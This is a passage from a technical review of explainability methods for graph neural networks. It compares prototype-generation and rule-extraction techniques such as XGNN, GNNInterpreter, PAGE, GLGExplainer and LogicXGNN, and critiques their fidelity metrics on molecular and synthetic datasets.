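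The remedy is to replace $H(Y \mid G')$ with the cross-entropy between the label and the GNN's prediction for $G'$. An arbitrary code no longer works, because the GNN has to predict the label correctly from the explanation alone. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already do this, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, although the earlier papers justified it as a convenient approximation. The theorem is a problem for the theory used to describe these methods more than for the methods themselves. But the remedy depends on how the GNN responds to a small fragment, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar graphs.

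### Differences between models

An explainer that works well on one GNN may do badly on another. Most early benchmarks could not detect this because they tested a single GNN design, as Longa, Azzolin and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024). Their study ran twelve instance-level explainers on eight designs.

In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same explainer to eight models. They used gradients to pick the top 10% of edges within two steps of a node, combined fidelity plus and fidelity minus into one score, subtracted the score for randomly chosen edges, and multiplied the result by 100. A result of zero means no better than chance. Averaged over eight node classification datasets, GFT, a pretrained graph model, scored 31.3. GraphSAGE, an older and simpler design, scored 27.2, and GIT,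 another pretrained model, scored 24.3. None of the other five models exceeded 14.0. Results also varied by dataset, with GraphSAGE scoring 51.8 on WikiCS and 12.0 on Citeseer.

Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation is not necessarily faithful. That is fair, but they tested only one way of choosing edges, and it was a simple one. A low fidelity score could mean that the model's predictions depend on many edges, so that no small set explains them, or that gradients are a poor guide to that model and a search like SubgraphX's would do better. Either way, a fidelity result from one GNN is weak evidence about another, and anyone who relies on instance-level explanations should test them on the model they use.

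### Reading the explanations together

Even if all of these problems were solved, a faithful explanation for each of the 2,401 mutagens in the Mutagenicity collection would only give a chemist a set of molecules with some atoms highlighted. Someone would still have to read and combine them to find out what the GNN has learned about mutagenicity.

Luo and colleagues made this criticism of GNNExplainer in 2020, but their own method, PGExplainer, only partly addresses it because it also returns one mask per input.

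Software can do some of the combining, but the task is difficult. Ying and colleagues suggest aligning the explanations of a class to form a prototype, but note that finding the largest subgraph common to several graphs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Explanations are also noisy. If one includes an extra carbon atom and another misses an oxygen, somebody has to decide whether both represent nitro groups.

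The collected explanations may lack some of the necessary evidence. If the chemist explains only the molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagenic, a nitro group might appear in most of the explanations and look like a reliable sign of the class. To find out how often the GNN classifies nitro compounds as non-mutagenic, the chemist also has to check the other molecules for nitro groups.

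## The case for one representative graph per class

The chemist could read one graph that stands for everything the GNN classifies as mutagenic, rather than 2,401 explained molecules. A graph of ten atoms takes a minute to read and is about what the model has learned in general. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *XGNN*, where they introduced what they took to be the first class-level method for GNNs, although GNNExplainer had included a rough version a year earlier. They accept that the result is less precise than an instance-level explanation.

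*PAGE*, the 2022 paper on prototypes, adds that a deployed GNN will receive inputs unlike those in its training data, and that understanding its general behaviour helps to predict what it will do with them.

*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) is more concerned with GNNs that have a default class. For example, such a GNN classifies a molecule as harmless unless it finds evidence of mutagenicity, so nothing in a harmless molecule accounts for its label. The paper cites earlier work to argue that no instance-level method can explain these predictions faithfully. That claim is a little too strong, since an instance-level explainer could correctly highlight nothing, but one graph per class does make the asymmetry between the classes easier to notice.

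### A wrong lesson in an accurate model

The best evidence for the approach is a case where it exposed a mistake that test accuracy had hidden. Wang and Shen trained a GNN to recognise four motifs in graphs with coloured nodes, including House-X, a five-node house with both diagonals drawn across its square. Graphs with no complete motif formed the class Others. The GNN classified 99.64% of test graphs correctly.

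Their method, GNNInterpreter, then generated a graph for the House-X class. TheGNN gave it a probability of 1, although it was not a House-X. After comparing it with a real House-X, Wang and Shen guessed that the GNN's prediction depended on how many differently coloured neighbours certain nodes had, whatever the overall shape. They drew eight false motifs that fitted this guess and attached each one to the same 5,000 graphs. The correct class was always Others, but the GNN classified 66% of the resulting graphs as House-X, with rates from 55% to 88% depending on the motif.

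The training data probably explain the error. Wang and Shen made the Others graphs by deleting one edge from a real motif, which always leaves two nodes one neighbour short. Counting neighbours was therefore enough to separate the classes, and the test set had the same flaw.

Wang and Shen repeated the exercise for Complete-4, a motif of four nodes all joined to each other. Six of seven false motifs fooled the GNN about 60% of the time. The seventh fitted the guessed rule equally well but fooled the GNN in only 2 of 5,000 graphs. They conclude that their account of the GNN was correct, but the seventh motif suggests that it was incomplete. The generated graph helped them guess a useful rule, but they needed a separate experiment to find out how far it held.

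### Aligning explanations of single predictions

There are several ways to get a representative graph, and the most direct is to combine instance-level explanations. GNNExplainer's second stage does this in three steps:

1. Average the vectors of all the inputs in the class and take the input closest to the average as the reference.
2. Align every other explanation with the reference's explanation, so that corresponding nodes have the same position.
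3. Take the median of the aligned explanations.

For the second step, Ying and colleagues represent each explanation by its adjacency matrix $A_v$, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and its feature matrix $X_v$. With $A^*$ and $X^*$ for the reference, they look for the alignment $P$ that solves

$$\min_P \; |P^T A_v P - A^*| + |P^T X_v - X^*|$$

Each entry of $P$ measures how strongly a node in one explanation corresponds to a node in the other. The first term penalises mismatched edges, and the second penalises matching different kinds of node, such as an oxygen with a carbon.

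Taking the median then removes noise. A nitrogen–oxygen bond that appears in nine of ten explanations has a median of 1 and stays in the prototype, while a bond to a stray carbon that appears in only two has a median of 0 and is dropped.

The evidence for this method is thin. Ying and colleagues describe combining ten explanations from one class and show a prototype for mutagenic molecules that contains the nitro group, but they give no numerical results. They add that finding efficient methods of this kind needs more research.

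The median can also leave out reasons that apply to only a minority of the class. In the invented example of 200 molecules, 60 of the 100 molecules that the GNN calls mutagenic contain a nitro group and 30 contain an amine without one. A median over good explanations of all 100 would keep the nitro group and drop the amine. If no single reason covered more than half of the class, the median could drop everything.

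### XGNN: building a graph step by step

XGNN ignores the real molecules and looks for whatever graph the GNN scores highest:

$$G^* = \arg\max_G P(f(G) = c)$$

Here $f$ is the trained GNN and $c$ is the class. Researchers had long done the equivalent for image classifiers by starting with a random image and adjusting its pixels along the gradient of the class score. Yuan and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for graphs. An edge is either there or not, so one can't adjust it slightly. Gradient descent also can't directly enforce rules such as an atom's valency, the maximum number of bonds it can form.

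XGNN instead trains a second network to build graphs by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It usually starts from one carbon atom. At each step the generator chooses an atom in the current graph and joins it either to another atom already there or to a new one. The reward for a step that produces $G_{t+1}$ is

$$R_t = \left[p(G_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\right] + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[p(\tilde{G}_i) - \frac{1}{\ell}\right] + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

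where $p$ is the GNN's probability for the class and $\ell$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a graph at 0.90 earns 0.40 and a graph at 0.30 loses 0.20. The middle term looks ahead. The generator finishes the graph $m$ times (ten in the experiments), giving $\tilde{G}_1$ to $\tilde{G}_m$, and averages their scores, so a step can earn credit for what it leads to. The last term penalises duplicate edges and atoms with too many bonds. If the total is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

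Yuan and colleagues tested XGNN on a GNN that separates cyclic from acyclic graphs with an accuracy of 0.978. The graphs XGNN generated for the cyclic class always contained a cycle, and those for the acyclic class never did. With a limit of three nodes, the best cyclic graph reached a probability of 0.75, the highest possible at that size.

On MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules, the graphs generated for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and nitro groups, while those for the harmless class often contained chlorine. But when the generator had to start from a chlorine atom, it still found a five-atom graph that the GNN classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a weakness in the GNN. A simpler reading is that finding chlorine in a few high-scoring graphs was not enough to show that chlorine makes the GNN classify a molecule as harmless.

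The experiments on XGNN covered only graph classification, and there was no earlier method to compare it with. In their survey later the same year, Yuan and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether XGNN would work for classifying nodes.

### GNNInterpreter: learning a distribution over graphs

GNNInterpreter has the same aim but needs neither a second network nor hand-written rules. Its objective is

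$$\max_G \; \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\right)$$

The first term is the GNN's raw score for the class, before the conversion to a probability. In the second term, $\psi(G)$ is the GNN's vector for the generated graph, and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average vector of the real training graphs in the class. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The second term is meant to keep the generated graph near real data. Wang and Shen set its weight $\mu$ to 10 for MUTAG, where graphs must follow chemical rules, and to 1 elsewhere.

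Because an edge is either present or absent, it can't be adjusted gradually, so GNNInterpreter learns a probability for every possible edge and for every possible type of each node. It draws soft samples using the same reparameterization trick as PGExplainer, averages the objective over ten of them, and adjusts the probabilities to increase that average. Penalties limit the graph's size and encourage it to stay connected. Once the probabilities settle, the method can draw any number of finished graphs from them.

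Wang and Shen generated 1,000 graphs per class for a GNN trained on MUTAG. The GNN gave the intended class an average probability of 1.000 for both classes, compared with 0.986 and 0.991 for XGNN's graphs. Their method took 12 seconds per class to train, compared with 128 for XGNN. The score for the harmless class means little, however, because random graphs scored 0.932. The GNN classifies almost any graph as harmless by default unless it contains strong evidence of mutagenicity.

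The graph for the mutagenic class contained five nitro groups. To test whether the GNN relied on them, Wang and Shen took 1,000 small random graphs and attached five groups of three atoms to each. They varied how many of the five were nitro groups.

| Nitro groups attached | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs classified as mutagenic, out of 1,000 | 16 | 35 | 83 | 242 | 604 | 929 |

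A single nitro group barely affects this GNN's prediction, but four or five usually determine it. This fits MUTAG, where every molecule is a nitro compound, so having one nitro group does not distinguish the classes. An instance-level explanation that highlighted a single nitro group would have given a simpler but less accurate account of the model.

Wang and Shen conclude that the GNN responds to the number of nitro groups. Their test can't distinguish the number from the proportion, because they always attached 15 atoms. The proportion seems more likely, since this GNN averages its node vectors in the readout and an average doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

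Wang and Shen could not get comparable results from XGNN when they trained their own GNN on the cyclic and acyclic graphs. Even after extensive tuning, XGNN never produced a graph of more than two nodes, and the graphs it generated for the cyclic class received an average probability of 0.076 from the GNN. This wasn't an exact replication, because they couldn't load the original GNN, and they may not have got the best out of a rival's method. Still, the result suggests that XGNN is hard to use on a new model.

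### PAGE: finding the graph in real data

PAGE instead copies its prototype from real graphs. It takes the training graphs that the GNN assigns to the class and sorts their vectors into clusters, two per class in the experiments. From each cluster it picks the three graphs closest to the centre, using a distance that accounts for the cluster's shape.

The next task is to find what the three graphs share. PAGE considers every set of three nodes, one from each graph, and scores how well their vectors match:

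$$s(v_1, v_2, v_3) = \sum_{d} v_{1d}\, v_{2d}\, v_{3d}$$

The sum runs over the positions in the vectors. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 1) score 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. If the third were (0, 3, 0) instead, the score would be zero, because every position would have a zero in at least one vector. PAGE also rules out sets whose nodes have different features, so a carbon atom can only match other carbon atoms.

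PAGE normalises the scores and starts the search from the best match. It then moves to the neighbours of those three nodes, adds the best match among them, and continues in the same way. This produces one subgraph in each of the three molecules. PAGE runs each subgraph through the GNN and keeps the one with the highest class probability. It repeats the search from up to five starting points and returns the best subgraph overall as the cluster's prototype.

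*PAGE* compares prototypes with the known motif by counting the nodes and edges they share and dividing by that count plus the number of extra and missing ones, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Dataset | PAGE | XGNN | GNN's test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-house | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| BA-grid | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Benzene | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Solubility | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

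PAGE scores best in every comparison, but the scores measure how well a prototype matches known chemistry or the planted motif, not how well it matches what the GNN relies on. The best match in the table is for the least accurate GNN, which is wrong on more than a quarter of molecules. That GNN may well rely on something other than the textbook groups, in which case a prototype showing those groups would be misleading.

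A more direct test in the same paper trained a series of GNNs on data with up to half of the labels corrupted, and checked whether better GNNs gave the prototype a higher probability. On Benzene, where the task is to detect a ring of six carbons, the rank correlation was 0.24 for PAGE and −0.31 for XGNN. XGNN had produced six carbon atoms without closing the ring. The negative correlation suggests that XGNN's search failed, rather than that the GNN didn't need a closed ring, because the GNNs that had learned the task better tended to give XGNN's graph a lower probability.

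PAGE needs little data. Given only ten graphs and no clustering, it still found the carbon ring in all five trials and a complete house in four of five. But it missed that some graphs in the house class contain two houses. Adding clustering produced a prototype for each kind, which means more than one graph per class. The user also has to choose the number of prototypes in advance. *PAGE* calls this its main limitation.

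The method also needs the graphs in a class to share a structure. On a dataset of sentences turned into graphs, with words as nodes, PAGE picked out typical sentences for each sentiment but found no common subgraph.

### Why generated molecules lack rings

XGNN has trouble generating benzene because it builds a molecule one bond at a time. Suppose the generator has made a chain of six carbons. It could join any of the ten pairs of carbons that don't yet share a bond, but only joining the two end carbons makes a ring of six. The other nine choices make a smaller ring with loose ends. The generator could also attach a new atom of any of MUTAG's seven types to any of the six carbons, which adds 42 options, so only one of the 52 possible steps is right. The graph contains no ring until that step, so the GNN's score for the current graph doesn't directly reward being close. Looking ahead helps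 only if some of the ten trial completions close the ring.

GNNInterpreter has a different problem, because it draws each edge independently. A six-atom ring needs six of the 15 possible edges to be present and the other nine to be absent. If each of the 15 has a 0.9 chance of being correct, all 15 are correct in only about 21% of samples. Training can push the edge probabilities closer to 0 and 1, but the method does not treat the ring as a unit.

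Yu and Gao (2024), in *MAGE*, build molecules from larger pieces. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the training molecules at the bonds that link one part to another, which leaves rings and other small groups intact as motifs.
2. For each molecule, learn a weight for each of its motifs, so that the weighted sum of the motifs' vectors leads the GNN's classifier to the same prediction as the whole molecule's vector.
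3. Score each motif for each class, by multiplying its weight in each molecule by the GNN's probability of the class for that molecule and averaging over the molecules that contain it. Keep the motifs above a threshold.
4. Train a generator to assemble the remaining motifs into molecules that resemble the training data and that the GNN assigns to the class.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose a nitro group has weights of 0.6 and 0.5 in two molecules, which the GNN predicts to be mutagenic with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The nitro group's score for the mutagenic class is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8)/2 = 0.47. A motif with a high weight only in harmless molecules would score much lower.

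A benzene ring is now a single piece, so the generator can add it in one step. For Mutagenicity, Yu and Gao measured the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, averaged over the two classes.

| Method | Chemically valid | Average probability of intended class |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 29.5% | 0.941 |
| GNNInterpreter | 16% | 0.924 |
| MAGE | 100% | 0.996 |

MAGE's molecules were also all valid on the other five datasets, largely because of its design. The same design limits MAGE to showing structures made of pieces that its cutting procedure recognises. If a GNN had learned to respond to half a ring, XGNN might reveal this, but MAGE probably could not. The method is also currently specific to molecules, since there is no equally natural way to divide a payment network into parts.

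### Prototypes learned during training

All of these methods explain a GNN that someone has already trained. ProtGNN (2022) and PGIB (2023) are self-explainable GNNs that learn prototypes as part of the model. Each class has a few prototype vectors, which start out random. To classify a molecule, ProtGNN computes its vector $h$ and compares it with every prototype $p$:

$$\text{sim}(p, h) = \log\left(\frac{\lVert p - h \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert p - h \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

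With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, an exact match has a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a squared distance of 100 gives 0.01. A final layer converts the similarities into a score for each class. Training reduces the classification error while pulling each molecule towards a prototype of its own class and pushing it away from those of other classes. It also keeps the prototypes of one class from becoming copies of each other.

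ProtGNN's prototypes are vectors, which people can't interpret directly, so it periodically projects them onto real data. For each prototype, it searches the training molecules of the same class for the subgraph whose vector is nearest, using the same kind of tree search as SubgraphX, and replaces the prototype with that subgraph's vector. The chemist can then look at the subgraph.

Many atoms in a molecule have nothing to do with its label, but they all affect $h$. PGIB therefore follows the graph information bottleneck to extract a subgraph that retains information about the label and discards most of the rest. It compares only this subgraph with the prototypes.

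Built-in prototypes take part in the model's calculation, whereas a post-hoc prototype may have nothing to do with how the model works. But the model compares vectors, and a chemist may see little in common between two graphs whose vectors are similar. Researchers have therefore used masking to test whether the matched parts matter to individual predictions. A bank that already has a trained GNN would also have to replace it to use built-in prototypes.

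### Prototypes for graphs that change

*DGPExplainer* (Hu, Fan and Li, 2026) applies the same mechanism post hoc to explain GNNs for dynamic graphs, which are sequences of snapshots of a changing network. A representative example for these graphs also has to be a sequence, because the order of events may determine the class.

DGPExplainer first uses an instance-level method, a version of PGExplainer in the main experiment, to find the important moments and subgraphs in each sequence. It then trains a classifier with prototype vectors, which Hu and colleagues describe as similar to ProtGNN's, to reproduce the original model's predictions from those subgraphs. Each snapshot becomes a list of zeros and ones that records which prototypes are present. A sequence model learns which lists tend to follow which in each class and generates new sequences. DGPExplainer keeps the generated sequence whose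 prediction best matches the class and fills it in with real subgraphs.

The main test used 1,000 synthetic sequences in which a wheel, a house and a grid appear in an order that determines the class. Three of the six possible orders each have their own class, and the other three share a fourth. Hu and colleagues adapted XGNN and GNNInterpreter to produce sequences and ran every method ten times.

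| Method | Model assigns explanation to intended class | Explanation matches a planted order | Planted orders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGPExplainer | 93.3% | 93.3% | 62.2% |
| Adapted GNNInterpreter | 78.7% | 27.8% | 18.5% |
| Adapted XGNN | 46.7% | 14.2% | 9.4% |

The last column gives partial credit. Four explanations, one per class, can match at most four of the six orders, so the highest possible score is 66.7%. DGPExplainer comes close to that limit. A better search could not exceed it, because the fourth class has three separate patterns and one example can show only one of them.

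Hu and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of people with and without autism. The prototypes showed weaker connections around the posterior cingulate cortex in the autism group, as some earlier studies had found. That agreement is weak evidence about the model, which classified only 71% of the scans correctly.

### High scores for graphs that never occur

In the same experiment, the adapted XGNN produced an empty graph for one class, because the model favoured that class when given an empty input. This graph satisfies XGNN's objective and shows that the class is the model's default, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the model assigns real sequences to that class.

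The main weakness of searching for the highest-scoring graph is that the GNN scores every possible graph, including countless graphs it will never be given, and its training did not constrain most of those scores. In Yu and Gao's results, about 70% of XGNN's molecules and 84% of GNNInterpreter's could not exist, yet the GNN assigned the generated graphs to the intended class with average probabilities above 0.9. A search that uses only the score has no mechanism for favoring molecules that could exist.

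When Wang and Shen removed the term in their method that keeps the generated graph near the class's average vector, the raw score for the mutagenic class rose considerably and the nitro groups disappeared. They consider the higher-scoring graph uninformative because what matters is how the model behaves on real data.

That is reasonable for a chemist screening real compounds. It is less reasonable for a bank, because fraudsters can choose their own transactions and would like to find a strange graph that the GNN confidently classifies as legitimate.

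Every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so the average vector of the mutagenic class must partly reflect nitro groups, whatever the GNN uses to tell the classes apart. If nitro groups appear in the explanation only when the repair adds a pull towards that average, they may reflect the data more than how the model tells the classes apart. The separate experiment with zero to five nitro groups supports Wang and Shen's reading, but it used random graphs instead of molecules. A stronger test would add and remove nitro groups in real molecules.

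An average can also misrepresent a varied class. If half of the mutagens have vectors near (1, 0) and the other half near (0, 1), their average is near (0.5, 0.5), which may not resemble any of them. PAGE avoids this by using clusters. For a similar reason, GNNAnatomy explains groups within a class instead of giving a single explanation for the whole class.

PAGE and DGPExplainer take the prototype from real graphs, which rules out impossible structures. Unfamiliar inputs can still be a problem, because PAGE chooses among fragments by running each one through the GNN without the rest of its graph. Even so, a real fragment with a high score seems a safer guide to ordinary predictions than an invented graph with a slightly higher one.

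Even a realistic prototype doesn't show how much of the class it represents. A chemist would see the same nitro group, with a class probability of 0.99, whether 60 or only 6 of the 100 molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagenic contained one. To find out, the chemist would have to turn the prototype into a condition, such as "contains a nitro group", and check all the molecules against it.

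## The case for class patterns and logical rules

Suppose a generated prototype for the mutagenic class shows a carbon ring with a nitro group and a chlorine atom. It doesn't show whether the GNN needs the ring and the nitro group together or the nitro group alone. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues argue in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* that readers have to draw this conclusion themselves, and may draw different ones. A rule such as "contains a nitro group" leaves less to guess, and a chemist can count how often the GNN's predictions differ from the rule's.

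Lv and Chen (2023), in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, show why the count matters with an example from MUTAG. GNNExplainer produced a carbon ring with an NO2 group as an explanation for the mutagenic class. The GNN gave this fragment a mutagenic score of 0.99998, and 91.2% of the graphs in the class contain it, so it would make an excellent prototype. But 84.1% of the non-mutagenic graphs also contain it. If the classes were equal in size, a rule based on the fragment would have a precision of 0.912/(0.912 + 0.841) = 0.52, barely better than chance.

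### Choosing patterns by their errors

Lv and Chen's method, DAG-Explainer, makes these counts part of the search. It collects subgraphs of three to seven nodes that recur in the data and keeps those that the GNN assigns to the class when it gets them alone. It then looks for the set of patterns $E$ that maximises

$$J(E) = F(E) + \lambda_1 S(E) + \lambda_2 D(E) + \lambda_3 Z(E)$$

$F$ is the average score that the GNN gives to the patterns on their own. $S$ is the number of graphs in the class that contain at least one of the patterns, divided by the number of graphs in the whole dataset. $D$ falls when the patterns appear in other classes, and $Z$ falls as the set of patterns grows. The $\lambda$ weights let the user decide, for example, that false alarms matter more than coverage.

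There are too many possible sets to try them all, so DAG-Explainer adds one pattern at a time, choosing at random among those that raise $J$ the most. Lv and Chen run it 1,000 times and select the final set by a vote. They also prove that the result achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible score, but this fraction is too small to be useful in practice. With $|C|$ candidate patterns, it is on the order of $e^{-|C|/2}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ for 100 candidates.

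Lv and Chen's example of a good pattern is two oxygen atoms joined through a carbon atom, which has a GNN score of 1.0 and occurs only in the mutagenic class. However, a subgraph needs to occur in only 1% of MUTAG, or about two molecules, to become a candidate. Perfect precision can therefore be easy to achieve, which makes the coverage term necessary.

A set of patterns amounts to an "or" rule, in which any one pattern is enough. It can't express that the GNN requires two patterns together, or that one must be absent.

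### GLGExplainer: a formula over clustered explanations

To test for such combinations, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, created the BA-MultiShapes dataset, in which the class depends on how many of three motifs a graph contains. Their method, GLGExplainer, learns a Boolean formula, which combines true-or-false conditions using "and", "or" and "not":

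1. Run PGExplainer on every graph, discard the edges with low weights, and split the rest into connected pieces.
2. Use a small second GNN to turn each piece into a vector of ten numbers.
3. Compare each vector with a few learned prototype vectors, using the same similarity formula as ProtGNN, and assign the piece to the closest. The pieces that share a prototype form a "concept".
4. Describe each graph by a list of zeros and ones that records which concepts appear among its pieces.
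5. Train a small network to predict the original GNN's output from this list, and extract a formula from it.

Azzolin and colleagues trained steps 2 to 5 together. The loss favors agreement with the GNN and keeps every prototype near at least one piece and every piece near a prototype. The researchers chose the smallest number of concepts that gave satisfactory results on validation data, which was six for BA-MultiShapes and two for Mutagenicity.

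On test graphs, rule fidelity was 0.96 for BA-MultiShapes, 0.81 for Mutagenicity and 0.85 for a set of hospital contact networks, where the GNN had to predict whether the person at the centre was a doctor or a nurse.

The formula for BA-MultiShapes assigned graphs with all three motifs to class 1, although they belong to class 0. Azzolin and colleagues checked those graphs in the training set and found that the GNN had misclassified every one. This shared mistake is good evidence that the formula described the model and not just the data. Test accuracy could not have revealed the mistake, because such graphs are rare and none were in the test set.

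The Mutagenicity result is less impressive. The formula for the mutagenic class reduces to "nitro group", which agrees with textbook chemistry. But Azzolin and colleagues had chosen the cut-off for PGExplainer's edge weights to give the best match with the known motifs, so step 1 already used some of that chemistry.

Step 1 also introduces errors. If PGExplainer misses the nitro group in a molecule, the formula treats the molecule as having none. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the instance-level explanations directly affects fidelity, and suggest that fidelity might even be used to measure that quality. I doubt it would isolate that quality, since a low score could equally come from bad clusters or a bad formula.

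### GraphTrail: scoring computation trees

In *GraphTrail*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues object to this dependence on an instance-level explainer, which does not capture the behaviour of the model as a whole. They also point out that a concept in GLGExplainer is a vector, so the chemist sees one subgraph from the cluster, which may not look much like the others. They found, too, that the formula changed considerably with the choice of training data.

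GraphTrail builds its concepts from computation trees instead. A node's computation tree has the node at the root, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours below them, and so on for as many levels as the GNN has layers. Everything that can affect the node's vector is in this tree, so two nodes with identical trees get identical vectors. A molecule of 30 atoms has only 30 computation trees, far fewer than its possible subgraphs, which makes the search manageable:

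1. Build the tree for every node in the dataset and keep one copy of each distinct tree.
2. Give each tree a Shapley value. The trees are the players, and the value of a set of trees is how well the GNN predicts when only their vectors go into the readout.
3. Keep the $k$ trees with the highest values as concepts.
4. Search for a short formula over these trees that reproduces the GNN's predictions, using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". The search, called symbolic regression, minimises the number of disagreements plus a penalty for length.

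Step 2 needs no further message passing. If the readout is a sum, the graph's vector for a set of trees $S$ is

$$h_G^S = \sum_{i \in S} n_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the fixed vector for tree $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of nodes in the graph that have this tree. GraphTrail can therefore look up the vectors and add them, and it estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets.

The value in step 2 measures how well the GNN predicts the true label, but the formula in step 4 has to match the GNN's output. A tree that causes the GNN's mistakes would therefore get a poor Shapley value and might not appear in the formula.

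Trees are also difficult to show to a chemist, because different structures can have the same tree. In a two-layer GNN, an atom in a plain ring of five carbons has the same tree as an atom in a plain ring of six, since every atom in both rings has two carbon neighbours. The GNN can't tell these atoms apart, so the tree reflects the model accurately, but it doesn't determine which ring to draw.

### LogicXGNN: rules from hidden representations

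Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, take their conditions, which they call predicates, from the GNN's hidden vectors and from the shapes of real neighbourhoods:

1. For each node, compute a code for the shape of its surroundings, out to as many steps as the GNN has layers. Nodes whose surroundings have the same shape get the same code, whatever their features.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the GNN's output from the vectors of whole graphs. The tree identifies a few informative positions in the vector and a threshold for each.
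3. Apply those thresholds to every node's own vector, which gives a short string of zeros and ones. The shape code and this string together make one predicate.
4. Record which predicates occur in each training graph, and train another decision tree to predict the class from them. Every path through the tree is a rule.
5. For each predicate, collect the real neighbourhoods where it holds and train a small tree on their features, to translate the string into a readable condition.

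For example, a predicate for molecules might translate into a particular shape with at least two carbon-oxygen bonds and no carbon-nitrogen bonds. In a toy case with five graphs, the procedure yields one rule, that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours.

Step 3 is approximate because its thresholds come from graph vectors, which are averages over nodes. If the average exceeds a threshold, at least one node must exceed it too, but a node can exceed it when the average doesn't. Step 4 uses only the training graphs that the GNN classifies correctly, so LogicXGNN could miss a systematic error like the one that GLGExplainer found in BA-MultiShapes.

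### Testing the rule that the reader sees

Geng and colleagues mainly criticize earlier methods for measuring fidelity using hidden concepts and then showing the user subgraphs. They propose testing the subgraphs themselves with a measure called "data-grounded fidelity". They search each test graph for the subgraphs in the rules and accept the answer only if exactly one class's rule applies and the GNN chose that class. Each class carries equal weight, so with two classes, a rule set that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

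The table compares the usual score, computed on concepts, with the new one, computed on subgraphs. BBBP has molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, NCI1 has molecules labelled by anticancer activity, and IMDB has networks of film actors.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, subgraphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, subgraphs | LogicXGNN, subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
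| BA-MultiShapes | 57.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% |
| BBBP | 52.5% | no rules | 97.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% | 39.0% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 | 58.1% | 9.6% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| IMDB | 53.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 35.4% | 74.2% |

GraphTrail fell from 97.2% to 50.0% on BBBP because none of its subgraphs was chemically possible. None matched any molecule, so the rules gave the same answer every time. Geng and colleagues traced this to a bug that puts atom labels in the wrong positions when GraphTrail turns trees back into subgraphs. A comment in GraphTrail's code marks this step as incorrect. The formula over trees may well have been faithful, but a chemist would have seen only the impossible subgraphs.

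GLGExplainer's subgraph for one class was sometimes part of its subgraph for the other, so the rules for both classes could apply to the same molecule.

I don't put much weight on the exact size of LogicXGNN's lead. Geng and colleagues report 57.5% and 62.2% for GLGExplainer on concepts, far below the 0.96 and 0.81 that Azzolin and colleagues reported for the same datasets, although Geng and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the original paper. They had to regenerate the PGExplainer explanations, and they found both methods very sensitive to settings and random seeds. Their test is also easier for LogicXGNN, which gets credit when its translated conditions hold, while the other methods must exactly match one subgraph per concept. The drop from concepts to subgraphs is more convincing because it compares each method with itself.

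### Rules about hidden units

*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the GNN's hidden units, which are the positions in a node's vector. A unit is active at a node if its value there is above zero. An activation rule links a set of units to a class, and a graph satisfies the rule if all of those units are active at the same node. In a GNN trained to distinguish houses from five-node rings, one rule required six particular units. Of the graphs that satisfied it, the GNN classified 474 as houses and 16 as rings.

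The INSIDE-GNN method gives higher scores to surprising rules. A unit that is active at 5% of nodes contributes 4.3 bits of information when it appears in a rule, while one that is active at 95% contributes only 0.07. INSIDE-GNN adds up this information over the graphs that satisfy the rule, divides it by a penalty that grows with the number of units, and subtracts the same quantity for the other class. After finding the best rule, it treats that rule's activations as known, so near-copies no longer score well.

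The search produced 20 to 60 rules for each of six datasets. A decision tree that used only the number of nodes satisfying each rule matched the GNN on 86% to 98% of test graphs, including 87% on Mutagenicity. The search took three minutes on the synthetic graphs, almost 12 hours on Mutagenicity and about two and a half days on a set of large protein graphs.

A chemist cannot interpret a rule such as "units 3, 6 and 7 are active", so INSIDE-GNN then tries to translate each rule into a subgraph or a numerical property that distinguishes the nodes where the rule holds. For the house rule above, it found nodes with two neighbours that are not joined to each other, one of which belongs to a triangle, which describes a corner on the floor of the house. On Mutagenicity, the subgraphs included NO2, NH2 and a group of six carbons. But the 87% figure applies to the rules over hidden units, and Veyrin-Forrer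 and colleagues scored each translation only by how well it picks out the nodes where the rule holds. Geng and colleagues' objection to concept-level fidelity therefore applies here too.

### Neurons as concept detectors

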